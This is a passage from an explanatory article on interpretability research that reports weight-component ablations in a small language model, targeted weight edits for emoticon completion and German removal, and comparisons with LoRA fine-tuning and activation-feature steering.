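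An ablation can be hard to interpret even when its effect is large. In the fourth attention layer, deleting all but one of the relevant output subcomponents lowered the probability of the closing bracket only to 0.498, but deleting the last one essentially destroyed the prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues think that this last subcomponent, though necessary for closing the bracket, mainly sets the typical size of the activations for everything that follows and does no sophisticated computation of its own.

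The researchers found a similar contrast when the model had to continue "The princess lost". The model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Six subcomponents alone raise this to 0.895, but under harmful masks the probability falls below 0.0005. A graph of 14 subcomponents obtained with random masks did no better under these masks. The graph trained to resist harmful masks has 150 subcomponents and keeps the probability at 0.443. The six subcomponents form two paths, one that carries the information that a princess is female and another that responds to the verb. They are enough to raise the score of "her", but they don't suppress the other paths that would raise the scores of different words.

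The six subcomponents correspond almost exactly to the strongest contributors among the 150, so one could treat the small graph as a summary of the large one. But small graphs can be a poor basis for comparing behaviours. The large graphs for the princess sentence and "The prince lost" both contain the whole path from the verb, while each six-subcomponent graph keeps a different piece of it. The small princess graph keeps two subcomponents in the third MLP layer, and the small prince graph keeps two in the first. Comparing only the small graphs would therefore wrongly suggest that the model handles the verb differently in the two sentences.

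It therefore makes little sense to ask for "the" circuit behind a prediction without saying what may happen to the rest of the network. One set of 14 subcomponents is enough when everything else is off, but 158 have to stay in place when the rest may vary, and a longer search might have required more. The researchers also let the search tune only the subcomponents that already mattered somewhere on the prompt, because with a single prompt they couldn't share masks across texts to keep it from exploiting noise.

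Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a large share of published circuits have the same weakness as their small graphs, because most methods for finding circuits don't search for harmful ablations. Their small graphs often gave the right word a much higher probability than the model did, which shows that the graphs left out whatever lowers the model's confidence. It would be useful to check attribution graphs of transcoder latents in the same way, by keeping the latents in a graph, varying the pruned ones, and seeing whether the prediction survives.

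### Changing how a model completes emoticons

Editing is a more demanding test than removal, because the editor has to predict what the network will do instead. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make their model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, so that it would predict "o" after the eyes. They couldn't simply change how the model treats a colon, because colons and semicolons have many other uses. But they found six subcomponents in the output matrix of the third MLP layer that were active on the first characters of emoticons and hardly anywhere else. They picked one and replaced its write vector:

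W′ = W − (u + α ô) vᵀ

Here u and v are the subcomponent's write and read vectors, ô is a unit vector in the direction that raises the score of "o", and α sets the strength of the edit. The formula removes the old piece, u vᵀ, and adds −α ô vᵀ. The new piece has a minus sign because v · x is negative where this subcomponent is active. If v · x is −4 and α is 3, the new piece adds 12 ô to the residual stream.

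The edit raised the probability of "o" after the eyes of emoticons, as intended. To judge its side effects, the researchers compared the edit with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common form of fine-tuning that trains a low-rank matrix and adds it to the original weights. They trained LoRAs for the weight matrix that had been edited, to predict "o" in the same places and keep predictions on the surrounding text unchanged. Then they measured how much each method changed the model's predictions on the 20 tokens on either side of an emoticon, and on text where the subcomponent didn't matter.

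With ten training examples, LoRA caused less disturbance than the manual edit near the emoticons, but more in the rest of the text. With 947 examples, LoRA caused less disturbance in both places. The manual edit used no examples directly, but it relied on a decomposition trained on about 13 billion tokens of text.

Bushnaq and colleagues warn that they cherry-picked the example. They chose it because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents that dealt only with emoticons, and most behaviours may not separate so conveniently. But they also used the first editing technique they tried, and a better one might cause fewer side effects. For example, they did nothing to avoid disturbing the layer between the edited matrix and the output.

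The experiment is better evidence for the read vector than for the whole subcomponent. It shows that v detects the start of an emoticon, because the edit took effect there and mostly not elsewhere. But the researchers discarded the original write vector, so the result doesn't show what the subcomponent did before the edit. Any direction that detects emoticons equally well, including one from a transcoder, might have worked in the same formula.

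### Removing German with a single number

One of the method's developers later tried a more restricted edit on the same model, in an informal experiment for a company hackathon in 2026, to destroy its ability to predict German while preserving its English. Training could change only the strength of one existing subcomponent, which had been automatically labeled as responding to German. About four tokens of German were enough to raise the model's loss on German to 10.83, the level of random guessing, while its loss on English rose by less than 0.1. LoRAs applied to all the decomposed matrices needed about 32 tokens for the same result.

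The developer acknowledged that the comparison is less favourable than it sounds. The decomposition had already been trained on a lot of German text, and choosing the subcomponent required a description of what activates it. Some of the reduction in data therefore depended on data that was not counted.

By mistake, the training penalised only damage to English. The LoRAs often ruined the model's French, Spanish and Italian along with its German. An earlier version of the edit, which adjusted 16 subcomponents with labels mostly about foreign languages in general, did the same. Adjusting only the German subcomponent left French and Spanish almost untouched. Restricting a LoRA to the same weight matrix didn't protect them, so the choice of subcomponent mattered and not just the choice of matrix. In this case, a readable label had led to a correct prediction about text that the training never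 used.

The prediction was not perfect, because the edit also damaged Italian, and a closer look suggested that the subcomponent was not purely German. The best setting also reversed the subcomponent's sign instead of removing it. The adversarial method tests strengths between zero and the normal value, so its training gave no assurance about the effect of a negative strength. The side effects were still small, which is encouraging, but this was one subcomponent, chosen from thousands because its label suited the task.

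### Editing with activation features

Researchers have tested activation features on much larger models. Replacing Texas latents with California ones in Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its answer as predicted. Ameisen and colleagues also found a fairly strong correlation between their graphs and the effects of ablating latents in the original model. The adversarial method's subcomponents were tested on a small model and a few selected behaviours. Measuring a similar correlation for subcomponents would make the two approaches easier to compare.

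Adding a direction to the residual stream affects every later layer that reads the stream, and the model returns to normal when the researcher stops. Editing a subcomponent instead changes what one matrix writes, and the change stays in the model. Both interventions can be limited to certain inputs, so selectivity is not a basic difference between features and weights. A subcomponent acts only where the activations line up with its read vector. A steering vector added to every token would also affect text on which nobody wanted a change, but researchers can restrict steering to tokens where a chosen latent is active.

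The comparison by Cao and colleagues provides the most direct evidence on editing weights. Transcoder-derived pieces did better than random edits, and the adversarial method's pieces mostly did not. Adding the ablation losses had mixed or negative effects, which casts some doubt on the idea that robust parts are easier to edit. These results don't contradict the emoticon and German ones, because Cao and colleagues applied the adversarial method to one matrix at a time, whereas the method's developers decomposed a whole model. They do suggest that the developers' successes may not carry over to other models without a lot of work.

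The two approaches can also be combined in one edit. Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025), whose work Cao and colleagues mention, used directions from sparse autoencoders to decide how to change a model's weights. Such an edit would be a useful baseline for the emoticon task. One could find a latent that responds to the start of an emoticon, use its read direction in place of v in the editing formula, and adjust α until this edit and the weight-component edit made "o" equally likely. If the latent-based edit caused no more disturbance elsewhere than the weight-component edit, the emoticon result would not favor weight components over features. If it caused much more, the weight component would have shown an advantage that comparisons with LoRA and random edits cannot measure.
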